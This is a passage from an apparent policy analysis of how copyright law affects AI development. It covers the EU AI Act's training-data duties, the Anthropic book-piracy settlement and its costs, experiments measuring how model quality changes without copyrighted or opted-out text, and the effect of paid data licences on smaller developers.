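The AI Act closes part of the gap by regulating the sale of a model. Article 53 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Under Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the policy duty applies wherever the model was trained, to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under looser copyright rules. These duties began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

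Quintais (2025) argues in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that the recital fits badly with copyright, which regulates training under the law of the place where it happens. It is unclear what a policy to "comply" requires of a developer that trained in Texas. Read literally, it requires nothing, since EU copyright law never applied to that training. That reading would make the recital pointless, so a court would probably look for another, but a recital can only help interpret the articles and cannot add a duty to them. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports Quintais's view that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

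The duty also differs from copyright. The European Commission enforces it and can fine a developer, but breaching the AI Act does not by itself turn training that was lawful in the United States into an infringement that a European author can sue over.

If the recital works as intended, a developer can escape it only by staying out of the EU market. Few large companies would give up that many customers to avoid honouring opt-outs. An American start-up might launch elsewhere first, but a European start-up that did the same would give up its home market.

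### Has anyone actually moved?

Much of the case that strict copyright rules drive AI development abroad comes from interested parties. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that countries with restrictive rules lose the chance to build models that understand their own languages and cultures. The US Justice Department, supporting OpenAI in court, said that such burdens help foreign adversaries "who are not so encumbered" (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). These predictions could be right, but neither is evidence that a company has relocated.

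Companies have withheld products from particular countries, though the best-known AI example had little to do with copyright. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to companies and individuals based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over whether data protection law allowed it to train on Facebook and Instagram posts.

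Google's closure of its news service in Spain is a clearer copyright case. Google closed the service in December 2014, when a new law required it to pay for showing snippets of articles and did not let publishers waive the fee. It reopened the service in 2022, after Spain had changed the law to allow individual deals. A compulsory payment can therefore make a company withdraw a product, but Google News carried no advertising and was cheap to abandon, unlike a chatbot with paying subscribers.

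If copyright mattered most in where frontier developers locate, Japan should have attracted them after 2019, but the leading ones are in the United States and China, where the legality of training is unsettled. This suggests that chips, capital and skilled staff matter more. It is only weak evidence against the relocation argument, because American developers may have expected to win on fair use and so had little reason to leave. A European developer can also use chips in the United States without moving its headquarters, even if its local rule is strict.

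Biga's point about local archives is more persuasive. A company can train a model abroad, but it cannot easily move a national library, so someone has to scan the books where they are. Strict scanning rules could therefore make models worse in smaller languages, wherever developers train them.

### What one country's brake does to the frontier

A copyright rule that slows all of the leading country's AI developers delays the global frontier by the length of the slowdown or by the country's lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose the country would reach a given level of capability six months before any other. If the rule delays its developers by two months, the world reaches that level two months later and the country stays ahead. If the rule delays them by twelve months, the world reaches that level six months later, and another country takes the lead.

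Strict rules would give China the lead only if they delayed American developers by more than the length of the American lead, and if those developers could not avoid the delay by training in Japan or Singapore. Comparing the delay with the lead also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace. If they rely partly on distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the United States would be less likely to lose its lead.

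Stricter rules in a country without a frontier developer have almost no direct effect on the global frontier. A strict training rule in Germany would do little to delay the best American models, but it could stop a German company from competing with them. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), writing about the Like Company case in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, warn that a rash judgment could push Europe towards a licensing economy served by non-European multinationals. European authors might then be paid, but mostly by companies that already lead in AI.

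## What does copyright liability cost a large developer and a small one?

In the US, the damages a developer owes for infringing copyright depend mainly on how many works it copied and much less on its revenue. Anthropic could afford to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. A company with a thousandth of its revenue could owe as much for the same books, and would then almost certainly have to close.

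### What a US court can order

A copyright owner who wins can claim actual damages, meaning her own losses plus any profit the copier made from her work. Both are hard to prove for one book among millions, so owners in AI cases usually want statutory damages instead, which require no proof of loss. A judge or jury chooses the amount within a range set by Congress, normally $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful copying, and the minimum falls to $200 if the copier reasonably believed it was not infringing. An owner generally qualifies for statutory damages only if she registered the work with the Copyright Office before the copying began or within three months of publication.

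The court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, judges have not granted one automatically to the winner. They consider, among other things, whether money would be enough and whether an injunction would harm the public. The question of public harm probably favours large developers, because shutting down a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would disrupt far more people than shutting down a start-up's.

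Finally, the statute lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. Pirated files clearly qualify. A model might also qualify if its weights count as a copy, and the New York Times asked in its complaint for the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. Such an order would slow a developer more directly than any other copyright remedy, since the developer would lose the model and have to train another. A narrower order may not be practical because, according to IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright*, it may be impossible to "untrain" a model on particular data once training has finished. But judges have discretion over whether to order destruction, and they might well hesitate to destroy a model worth billions over a small fraction of its training data.

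### Why the number of works matters so much

The statute allows one award per work, no matter how often the copier used the work or how much the copier earned. Two developers that trained on the same pirated books therefore face the same range of awards, even if one has a thousand users and the other a billion. Juries can take a defendant's wealth into account to some extent, because they consider how large an award would deter it. But they cannot go below the minimum for each book, which adds up quickly when a developer has copied hundreds of thousands of them.

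Most authors wouldn't sue over one book, because the lawyers would cost more than the award. A class action lets a few copyright owners sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class by finding that the claims are similar enough to try together. The result then binds everyone in the class who doesn't opt out.

The three authors who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* had six books at issue, so they could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages. On 17 July 2025, Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified a much larger class in his *Order on Class Certification* (2025). It covered books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, that had an ISBN or Amazon identification number and a timely copyright registration. He left out a third pirated collection, Books3, and the print books that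 Anthropic had bought and scanned.

Anthropic objected that "$150,000 times [five] million books", or $750 billion, would be ruinous. Authors Alliance (2025), which backed Anthropic's request for an appeal, multiplied the same maximum by seven million books to get more than $1 trillion. Alsup replied that the appeals court does not allow judges to refuse a class because the liability would be enormous, and that if it did, a company would become safer the more it copied. He was right that such a rule would be perverse, but Congress set the damages range long before anyone copied books by the million, and legislators probably did not have a trillion-dollar maximum in mind.

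### Why Anthropic settled

A jury was unlikely to award the maximum of $750 billion, but even the ordinary minimum of $750 a book would have come to $3.75 billion for five million books. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*, the company's chief financial officer told the court that it had raised $15 billion, expected no more than $5 billion of revenue in 2025 and would make a loss. He thought it "very unlikely" that Anthropic could get an appeal bond for the full amount, which a losing defendant usually has to post to stop the winner from collecting during an appeal. Anthropic could therefore have gone bankrupt before an appeals court ruled in its favor.

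In its motion to pause the case, Anthropic (2025) called the certification a likely "death-knell" and described itself as the smallest of the language-model companies facing similar suits. It had an obvious interest in making the threat sound severe. Alsup, who had set the trial for 1 December, refused on 11 August and said that any financial threat from a trial resulted from Anthropic's own conduct (Mealey's *Judge Won’t Stay AI Case While Anthropic Appeals Class Cert* (2025)). The two sides agreed on the main terms on 25 August, less than six weeks after certification, while Anthropic's request to appeal was still pending.

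The timing is good evidence that class certification led Anthropic to settle. But Alsup had already ruled that keeping the pirated copies was not fair use, so Anthropic would probably have paid something anyway. The appeals court never decided whether he was right to certify the class.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in instalments and to destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners gave up their legal claims over its past copying of the listed books, but kept any claims over its models' outputs and its future conduct. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026) puts the final count at 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before fees. Owners had filed claims for 91.3% of them by April.

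The number of books on the list is less than 7% of the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Some of those copies were duplicates, but many books were left out because nobody had registered them in time. Most web pages and comments are also unregistered, so copying them without permission carries much less financial risk than copying commercially published books, even when it is equally illegal.

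Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case from Alsup, also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they wanted to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that this left about $3,127 for each claimed work, which authors and publishers often split equally. Three law firms and a class member appealed in August, but the first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market listing that month made the last $450 million due within 30 days instead of in September 2027.

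The settlement did not affect any models. One class member asked the court to order their deletion, and Martínez-Olguín answered that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had also said that it did not use either library to train any commercially released model, which would have weakened the case for deleting a model.

### The same bill for two companies

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. The settlement equals about eight days of that revenue. A company earning $20 million a year would need 75 years to earn the same amount. The table shows how long each company would need to earn the total at different awards per work, for the same 482,460 works. It also includes Anthropic in 2025, assuming revenue of $5 billion, the upper limit the company gave.

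| Award per work | Total | Company earning $20 million a year | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, the reduced minimum | $96 million | 5 years | 7 days | Half a day |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million | 18 years | 26 days | 2 days |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion | 75 years | 110 days | 8 days |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | 724 years | 3 years | 78 days |
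| $150,000, the maximum for wilful copying | $72.4 billion | 3,618 years | 14 years | 13 months |

The settlement was harder to pay than the eight-day figure suggests. When Anthropic agreed to it, $1.5 billion was at least 30% of a year's revenue and a tenth of all the money it had raised. It could afford this because investors valued it on future growth. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* put the amount at less than 1% of the company's valuation, and Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round within days of agreeing the terms. Paying in instalments also helped, since only $300 million was due in the first weeks (AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). By October 2026, it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

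A company earning $20 million a year would go bankrupt rather than pay for 75 years, and the copyright owners would divide whatever it had left. Its investors would lose what they had put in but would not normally owe the rest of the debt. A small developer therefore risks losing the whole company, and that risk may put investors off long before any verdict.

Most of this cost is avoidable, because Anthropic's settlement was for pirating books, and Judge Alsup had already found its training to be fair use. The alternative, buying and scanning books, cost Anthropic "tens of millions of dollars" (Copyhype, 2025). That is a small fraction of the settlement but more than the $20 million company earns in a year, so a small developer would have to buy fewer books.

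### Ross and the other start-ups

Ross Intelligence closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the suit, as Brinsa recounts. The appeals court did not rule against it until five years later. The company's explanation is plausible, because a defendant has to pay its lawyers before the case is decided, whether or not it wins. But start-ups fail for many reasons, and a company that closes during a lawsuit has an incentive to blame the lawsuit.

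*Bartz* gives some idea of how large that expense can be. *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025) describes more than two million pages of documents from Anthropic, 20 depositions and a list of 41 potential expert witnesses, all in about a year. The authors' lawyers valued their own time, including work still to come, at $27 million. Anthropic's costs are not public, but its motion to pause the case listed lawyers from four firms. According to Traverse Legal's *AI Copyright Litigation*, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs in the cases against it. A company with $20 million of revenue could hardly defend such a case, even if it were sure of winning.

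Few of the best-known suits are against companies that small. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) put the number of US copyright suits against AI companies at about 47 in June 2025, and it has grown a lot since, but neither figure separates defendants by size. A rough count of 21 prominent suits, some of them now over, gives this picture:

| Main defendant | Suits |
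|---|---|
| Company with billions in revenue | 12: OpenAI (4), Anthropic (3), Databricks, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia |
| Start-up with substantial funding or revenue | 6: Stability AI (2), Cohere, Midjourney, Perplexity and Suno |
| Small start-up | 3: Lovo, Ross and Udio |

This sample probably overrepresents well-known companies, because suits against obscure ones get less attention. Still, the pattern fits Jing's argument that copyright owners have little reason to sue poor companies. Class actions help to explain it, because the lawyers who bring them are usually paid out of what they recover. They would be unlikely to put $27 million of work into suing a company that could not pay that much.

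That protection does not extend to suits by competitors. Thomson Reuters gained from stopping Ross whether or not it collected damages. Owners of large catalogues can also sue without a class action. Music publishers first sued Anthropic over about 500 works, and later filed a second suit that they expected to be among the largest non-class copyright cases ever filed in the United States (Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*). A start-up that generates music, or any other kind of work whose copyrights are held by a few companies, is therefore more exposed than one that trains on miscellaneous text. Udio, for example, stopped letting users download the songs they generated when it settled with Universal.

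Only one of the nine suits against start-ups, the one against Cohere, concerns a company whose main business is training general-purpose language models. So there is little direct evidence that lawsuits have pushed independent developers away from the frontier. But a count of defendants leaves out anyone who decided not to start a company because of the risk of being sued.

### Have the suits slowed the frontier?

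Litigation and AI capabilities have both grown very quickly since 2023. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025 it found that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. That November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of that trend.

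These figures show that lawsuits haven't stopped progress, but not that they have had no effect. Developers were also spending far more on chips and research over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown. Without the suits, the index might have risen 16 points a year instead of 14, and these figures would be the same. The suits might even have begun to slow progress just as something else sped it up.

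Comparing developers would be more informative than looking at one rising line. Anthropic paid the largest settlement and now has one of the two highest-scoring public models, which suggests that the payment did not set it back much relative to its rivals. But its main rivals were sued too, so a delay common to all of them would not show up in this comparison. American copyright owners have rarely sued Chinese developers, but comparing against them is also difficult because they have less access to advanced chips.

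According to Alsup's certification order, Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped training on pirated books, and it then looked for books to buy that were at least as good. The order does not identify the models, which may have been internal or may have used Books3. Anthropic began buying books in bulk in the spring of 2024, before the authors sued, so the prospect of liability may have mattered more than the suit. Copyright does seem to have slowed Anthropic, at least for a while, but a well-funded company could overcome the problem by spending tens of millions of dollars.

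The suits also took up the time of people who build models. In July and August 2025, the authors' lawyers questioned many of Anthropic's co-founders and the people in charge of pretraining. A few days of depositions and preparation would not delay a model much. The $1.5 billion settlement is a more plausible cause of delay, since the money could have paid for developing several leading systems. But it would have caused a delay only if Anthropic was short of money for chips, and investors gave the company nearly nine times as much in the month of the settlement.

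## Do models get worse without copyrighted text?

Models get worse without copyrighted text, but how much depends on which text the rule excludes and what people use the model for. In experiments, models lost almost no general ability when developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training. They lost more when developers used only text that anyone may freely reuse, and there is far too little of that text for a frontier training run. Performance seems to drop more on medical knowledge, smaller languages and facts from particular books than on general ability.

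OpenAI has made a much stronger claim. In a legal filing that *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) quotes, the company called it "impossible" to build the best current models without copyrighted works. Taken literally, this is almost certainly true, because copyright covers most of the web, including text that its owners give away under free licences. A more useful question is how good a model can be without unlicensed text. Researchers test this by training two models in the same way but leaving some sources out of one model's training data.

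### How much of the web has opted out

Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, though EU law can give an opt-out legal force. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, measured how quickly opt-outs spread after ChatGPT appeared. In less than a year, owners used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and in similar collections. Websites' terms of service restricted nearly 45% of that text in some way.

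*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) is a newer and much larger count, covering 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Web hosts and shop platforms had set 78% of the Czech opt-outs by default. Many owners of those sites may never have thought about AI training, and a developer probably loses little by skipping their product pages.

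Popular sites opt out of AI crawling much more often than less popular ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the top million sites, and 25.2% of the top thousand, fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys opt-outs therefore loses a small share of web pages but a large share of good journalism. The growth in blocking may be levelling off. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research that found blocking surged and then grew more slowly, while a few sites began to invite AI crawlers.

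### General ability

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens if a developer obeys every opt-out. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed pages from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed copying when the page was collected. This cut the collection by 8%. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Each had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The full model averaged 42.5 over ten benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, and the filtered model averaged 42.8, so there was no sign of an overall loss. But the filtered model did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on questions with deliberately misleading wording.

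This experiment probably understates the effect of a stricter rule. Most of the pages that stayed in were also copyrighted and unlicensed. The full collection was itself incomplete because it came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive whose crawler skips any site that blocks it when it visits. Lawenda found that site lists from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs for this reason.

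Swiss public institutions followed the same rule on a much larger scale when they trained Apertus, an open-weight model. The larger version in *Apertus* (2025) has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team applied opt-outs in place in January 2025 to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of its English text and 4% of its multilingual text. The model still scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language benchmarks. A developer can therefore obey opt-outs and train a capable model. But the team did not train the same model on unfiltered text, and Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out, so it is hard to say how much the filtering affected performance.

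Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested a much stricter rule. They collected eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or openly licensed, meaning that the owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The 30 sources include scientific papers, court decisions, patents, Wikipedia and open-source code. In their cleanest comparison, they trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8 over seven benchmarks. A model trained on FineWeb, which is carefully filtered but mostly unlicensed web text, averaged 43.7. Models trained on earlier openly licensed datasets averaged 36.2 to 37.6, so better collection alone closed about half of the gap.

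They then trained two larger models, called Comma, which on average beat Meta's early Llama models of the same size. But that average includes two coding tests, where Comma had a big lead. Any developer can train on openly licensed code, so this lead is weak evidence of how well models perform without unlicensed text. The table also gives the average without the coding tests.

| Model | Tokens read | All 11 benchmarks | The 9 that are not coding | HellaSwag |
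|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 7B | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| Comma 7B | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 |

Without the coding tests, Comma falls 1 to 1.5 points behind Llama. Its worst result is on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity. Doubling the training raised Comma's HellaSwag score by only 1.8 points, so the problem is probably the kind of text rather than the amount of training. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile has few personal blogs or tutorials and little writing about hobbies and sports.

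The bigger problem is that openly licensed text runs out. After Kandpal and colleagues removed duplicates and poor text, 1.8 of the eight terabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens. To train the first Comma model on one trillion tokens, they used most of the better sources six times, and for the second model they used some of them up to 16 times. Matching the 36 trillion tokens of Alibaba's Qwen3 would take about 78 passes through the filtered collection, and a model generally learns less from each repeat than from the one before. Qwen3's lead over Comma does not measure the value of unlicensed text, because Qwen3 also had much more training. But a developer limited to the Common Pile would have trouble making good use of that much training.

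A developer could lawfully use more text than the Common Pile contains, however. The collection is mostly English, and its makers discarded code in all but 15 programming languages. A developer could add text and code in other languages, or buy and scan print books if courts continue to allow that. Small models may not need more text. TinyComma, a model of 1.8 billion parameters described in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), was trained only on the Common Pile and did better than the other open models of about its size in the comparison. Its training used about 170 billion tokens, which the collection was large enough to supply without heavy repetition.

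### Smaller languages

Norwegian publishers asked to be paid if developers trained on their work, so the government asked the National Library to find out how much that work helps. As de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues report in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), the Library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. The basic dataset had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports and other public sources. The extended dataset added copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers, plus more foreign text to keep the balance of languages, for a total of 82 billion words. Two of the models were trained on the same number of tokens, one model on each dataset. Over 28 Norwegian tasks, the one trained on the extended dataset scored 6.73% higher.

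The researchers then gave the basic model extra training on particular kinds of text. Newspapers raised its score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The gains probably overestimate the effect of the texts themselves, because these models had about 16% more training than the basic one, and no model got the same extra training on ordinary text for comparison. Fiction lowered the score despite the extra training, but it made the model's writing more varied, and the researchers concede that they need better tests of creative writing.

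Copyrighted text mattered less when the models weren't trained from scratch. When the team started with Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mostly on English, the extended dataset made very little difference. Either a model already trained on a lot of text gains little from more, or Mistral 7B had already been trained on similar material. Its developer has not disclosed the training data. Training the models to follow instructions, using nearly 5,000 examples, also seemed to narrow the gap.

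After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, which the basic dataset already contained. The team removed about a billion words, trained replacement models, and found that they performed about as well as the originals. So even in a small language, losing a few publishers may do no harm, although losing all books and newspapers does. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch model, trained it on both the permissively licensed collection described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) and text that owners had licensed specially to the project.

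### Particular books and obscure facts

A model can do well on general tests and still fail questions about a particular novel. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) measured how much models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had learned from Books3, the pirated collection. They took up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3. In each passage they hid one name and asked the models to supply it. Even the best model averaged only about 15% correct.

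Models may do better on books in Books3 because those books are more popular, so the authors also used the fact that Books3 holds an unusual number of books from certain years, especially 2011 to 2014. They estimated how much better the models did on books from those years because the books were more likely to be in Books3. Access to a book raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o, which is 21 to 23% above their averages. The gain was 7 to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and there was no gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The effect was larger for less popular books, presumably because other websites have less information about them.

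This method could make the effect look too small. To create the test, Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book, and they got it from Library Genesis, another pirate library. Meta also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and if its models trained on the comparison books, those books were not a true comparison. The method could also make the effect look too large, since books from the 2010s may get more discussion online than older ones for reasons that their controls for popularity miss.

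Matthew Sag, a law professor, makes a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. He argues that the test measures memorisation and reveals almost nothing about whether a model can summarise, translate or reason. He is right about general ability, and the 21 to 23% does not measure a gain in overall quality. But the result still matters to anyone who wants a model to know what is in an obscure book.

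Books may also teach a model something more general. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted scientific papers, old novels and mathematical text less accurately when Books3 was left out of a late stage of their pretraining. The paper suggests that models benefit from long, well-organised writing by professionals. The finding fits poorly with the Norwegian result for fiction, though the two experiments tested different things.

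Opt-outs may cover a much larger share of obscure facts than of text. *SimpleQA* is a set of short factual questions, many with answers that appear on very few websites. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed 30.4% of the questions because their source sites had opted out of AI use, whereas Fan and colleagues lost 8% of text. The 30.4% probably overstates the share of facts lost, because some of the answers surely appear elsewhere and the question writers probably preferred reputable sources, which opt out more often.

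### News

Fan and colleagues also filtered out the sites of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which removed another 4% of the text. The model's average on general benchmarks was 42.6, about the same as before. It did no worse even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, probably because other sites repeat the news. After the filtering, 0.27% of documents still shared a passage of 50 tokens with a New York Times article, down from 0.35%.

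The Norwegian newspapers seem to have helped much more, but the two results are compatible. The Norwegian models had far less text to start with, and fewer websites would repeat a Norwegian story. The tests also covered many language skills, not just knowledge of the news.

Neither experiment covers very recent news. Copies and summaries take time to spread, and a model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff. Chatbots can answer questions about current events by fetching web pages, so an opt-out that also blocks fetching could make their answers worse even if it doesn't affect training. Fetching also carries more legal risk than training.

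### Medicine and other specialised fields

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on filtered text for 1.6 trillion tokens, then continued for another 100 billion with and without pages from medical sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a mixed set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news sites, or mathematics and science sites, had no consistent effect on the matching tests. The medical gains are small and come from one model per condition, so they are weak evidence at best. The same experiment with a model trained for only 100 billion tokens found no clear gain.

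Some of this loss comes from openly licensed sites that opted out, and a ban on unlicensed text would not cause it. One of the most heavily filtered medical sites belonged to BioMed Central, which publishes its articles under open licences. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was also among the most filtered sites, and its openly licensed posts supplied 13% of the text for the first Comma model. Open licences are common in science, and in the small-model comparison, the model trained on the Comma dataset slightly outscored the one trained on FineWeb on MMLU, a test of academic subjects (29.5 against 29.1).

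Uncertainty about licences can also keep a model from the public. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a model that judges medical evidence. The author released the version whose final training used only permissively licensed articles. The final training of the other version also used 1,226 articles with other terms or no stated licence, and the author kept that version private because it was unclear whether an open release would be legal.

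### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and tests on small models can miss a loss because the models retain so little of their training text. Fan and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, when guessing would get 25%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, got 89.8%. Jia and Nagaraj's null result for the smaller Llama model also suggests that a loss is harder to detect in small models. The experiments therefore probably understate how much knowledge of particular works a frontier model would lose. They may still be a reasonable guide to general ability, although nobody has publicly run the comparison at frontier scale. The closest evidence is the unspecified "performance hit" that Anthropic's models took when the company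 stopped using pirated books.

Pretraining is also no longer the only source of progress. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good answers. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it relies more on problems than on prose. Developers also buy data that does not exist on the web. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe Mercor, a company that connects AI labs with experts who write training material, and put its annual revenue at $450 million. A ban on unlicensed text would barely affect progress from these methods.

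Synthetic data (text written by a model) can partly replace real text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that rewrites a limited stock of real text in new words and formats. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make the rewrites useful and accurate. On their measure of how well the new text replaces additional real text, the method scored 79%, compared with 39% for asking a model to rewrite the text. They tested it on models with 400 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that synthetic data can fully replace varied real data, especially in unusual cases and new fields, and note that no one has measured how far developers can substitute one for the other.

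Synthetic data may also carry over what the model that generated it learned from copyrighted works. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic data from the Common Pile because the law on this is unsettled. If a country banned unlicensed training but let developers keep their existing models, the leading companies could keep generating text with models already trained on copyrighted books. A new developer would have to use someone else's model to do the same.

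Copyrighted text therefore probably matters less than it used to for further gains in reasoning and coding. It still matters for the pretrained model that reinforcement learning starts from, and for knowledge that a model can only get by reading. Requiring developers to obey opt-outs would slow frontier AI only slightly, while limiting them to openly licensed text would slow it much more, mainly because there is too little of that text. We can't tell from these experiments how many months of delay the lost benchmark points represent.

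## Do paid licences for training data shut out smaller developers?

Paid licences for training data put smaller developers at a disadvantage, but there is little evidence so far that they have shut any out. The biggest deals cost far more than a start-up could pay. But most seem to leave the seller free to sell the same material to others, and a developer can build a good general model without it. The larger danger is that each deal makes it easier to persuade a court that every developer has to pay.

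### What the deals cost

Many data deals are confidential, so the known prices come from press reports and sellers' statements to investors. These sources overrepresent large sellers, which have more reason to announce a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Reported price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Reddit | $60 million a year | No, OpenAI also has a deal with Reddit |
| OpenAI | News Corp | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Unclear |
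| Amazon | The New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Associated Press | Not disclosed | No, the agency also supplies Google |
| OpenAI | Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher | At least $16 million a year | No, the publisher later signed with Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher | More than $10 million as a first payment | No |
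| Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Shutterstock, a photo library | $25 million to $50 million each at first | No, Shutterstock sold to all four |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | $5,000 a book for three years | Not reported |

Kristelia García, a law professor, describes deals like these as exclusive and warns that they put a "data moat" around the leading companies. But two of her examples aren't exclusive, since Reddit and the Associated Press have each sold to both OpenAI and Google. The economist Christian Peukert argues more carefully that a long contract, a volume discount or early access can favour one buyer even when others are allowed to buy.

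Price is the more obvious obstacle. A newcomer that bought access to News Corp, Reddit and the New York Times on the terms in the table would pay about $130 million a year, a large addition to the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system. But it might not need the licences, since the small models that Fan and colleagues trained without news sites lost no general ability. The newcomer's product would be weaker if its chatbot could not show current articles in its answers, but its model may be just as capable.

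García also argues that archives from before about 2022 will become more valuable as AI-written text fills the web. This is probably true, but anyone can still download Common Crawl's early snapshots of the web, so a newcomer mainly needs the legal right to train on them.

### Paying for what may be free

Lemley and Noti-Victor worry that licensing deals will take away that right. Their theory of anticompetitive acquiescence has four steps:

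1. When owners began suing in 2022, there was no market for training licences, which helped the developers' fair use defence.
2. Large developers then started paying some owners, including ones that had not sued them. Amazon's deal with the New York Times is an example.
3. Those payments are evidence of a market. If courts count lost fees in that market as harm, every developer will find it harder to defend training without a licence.
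4. The large developers have already trained models without paying and can afford the fees from now on. A new developer must pay before it has any revenue, or take a bigger legal risk than the large ones took.

Lemley and Noti-Victor say something similar happened in music. For almost a decade, streaming services paid royalties that they arguably did not owe, and Congress then made the payments mandatory with little controversy. They contrast this with Google Books, where a judge rejected a settlement that would have set up a licensing scheme for scanned books, partly because it might have harmed competition. Google later won on fair use.

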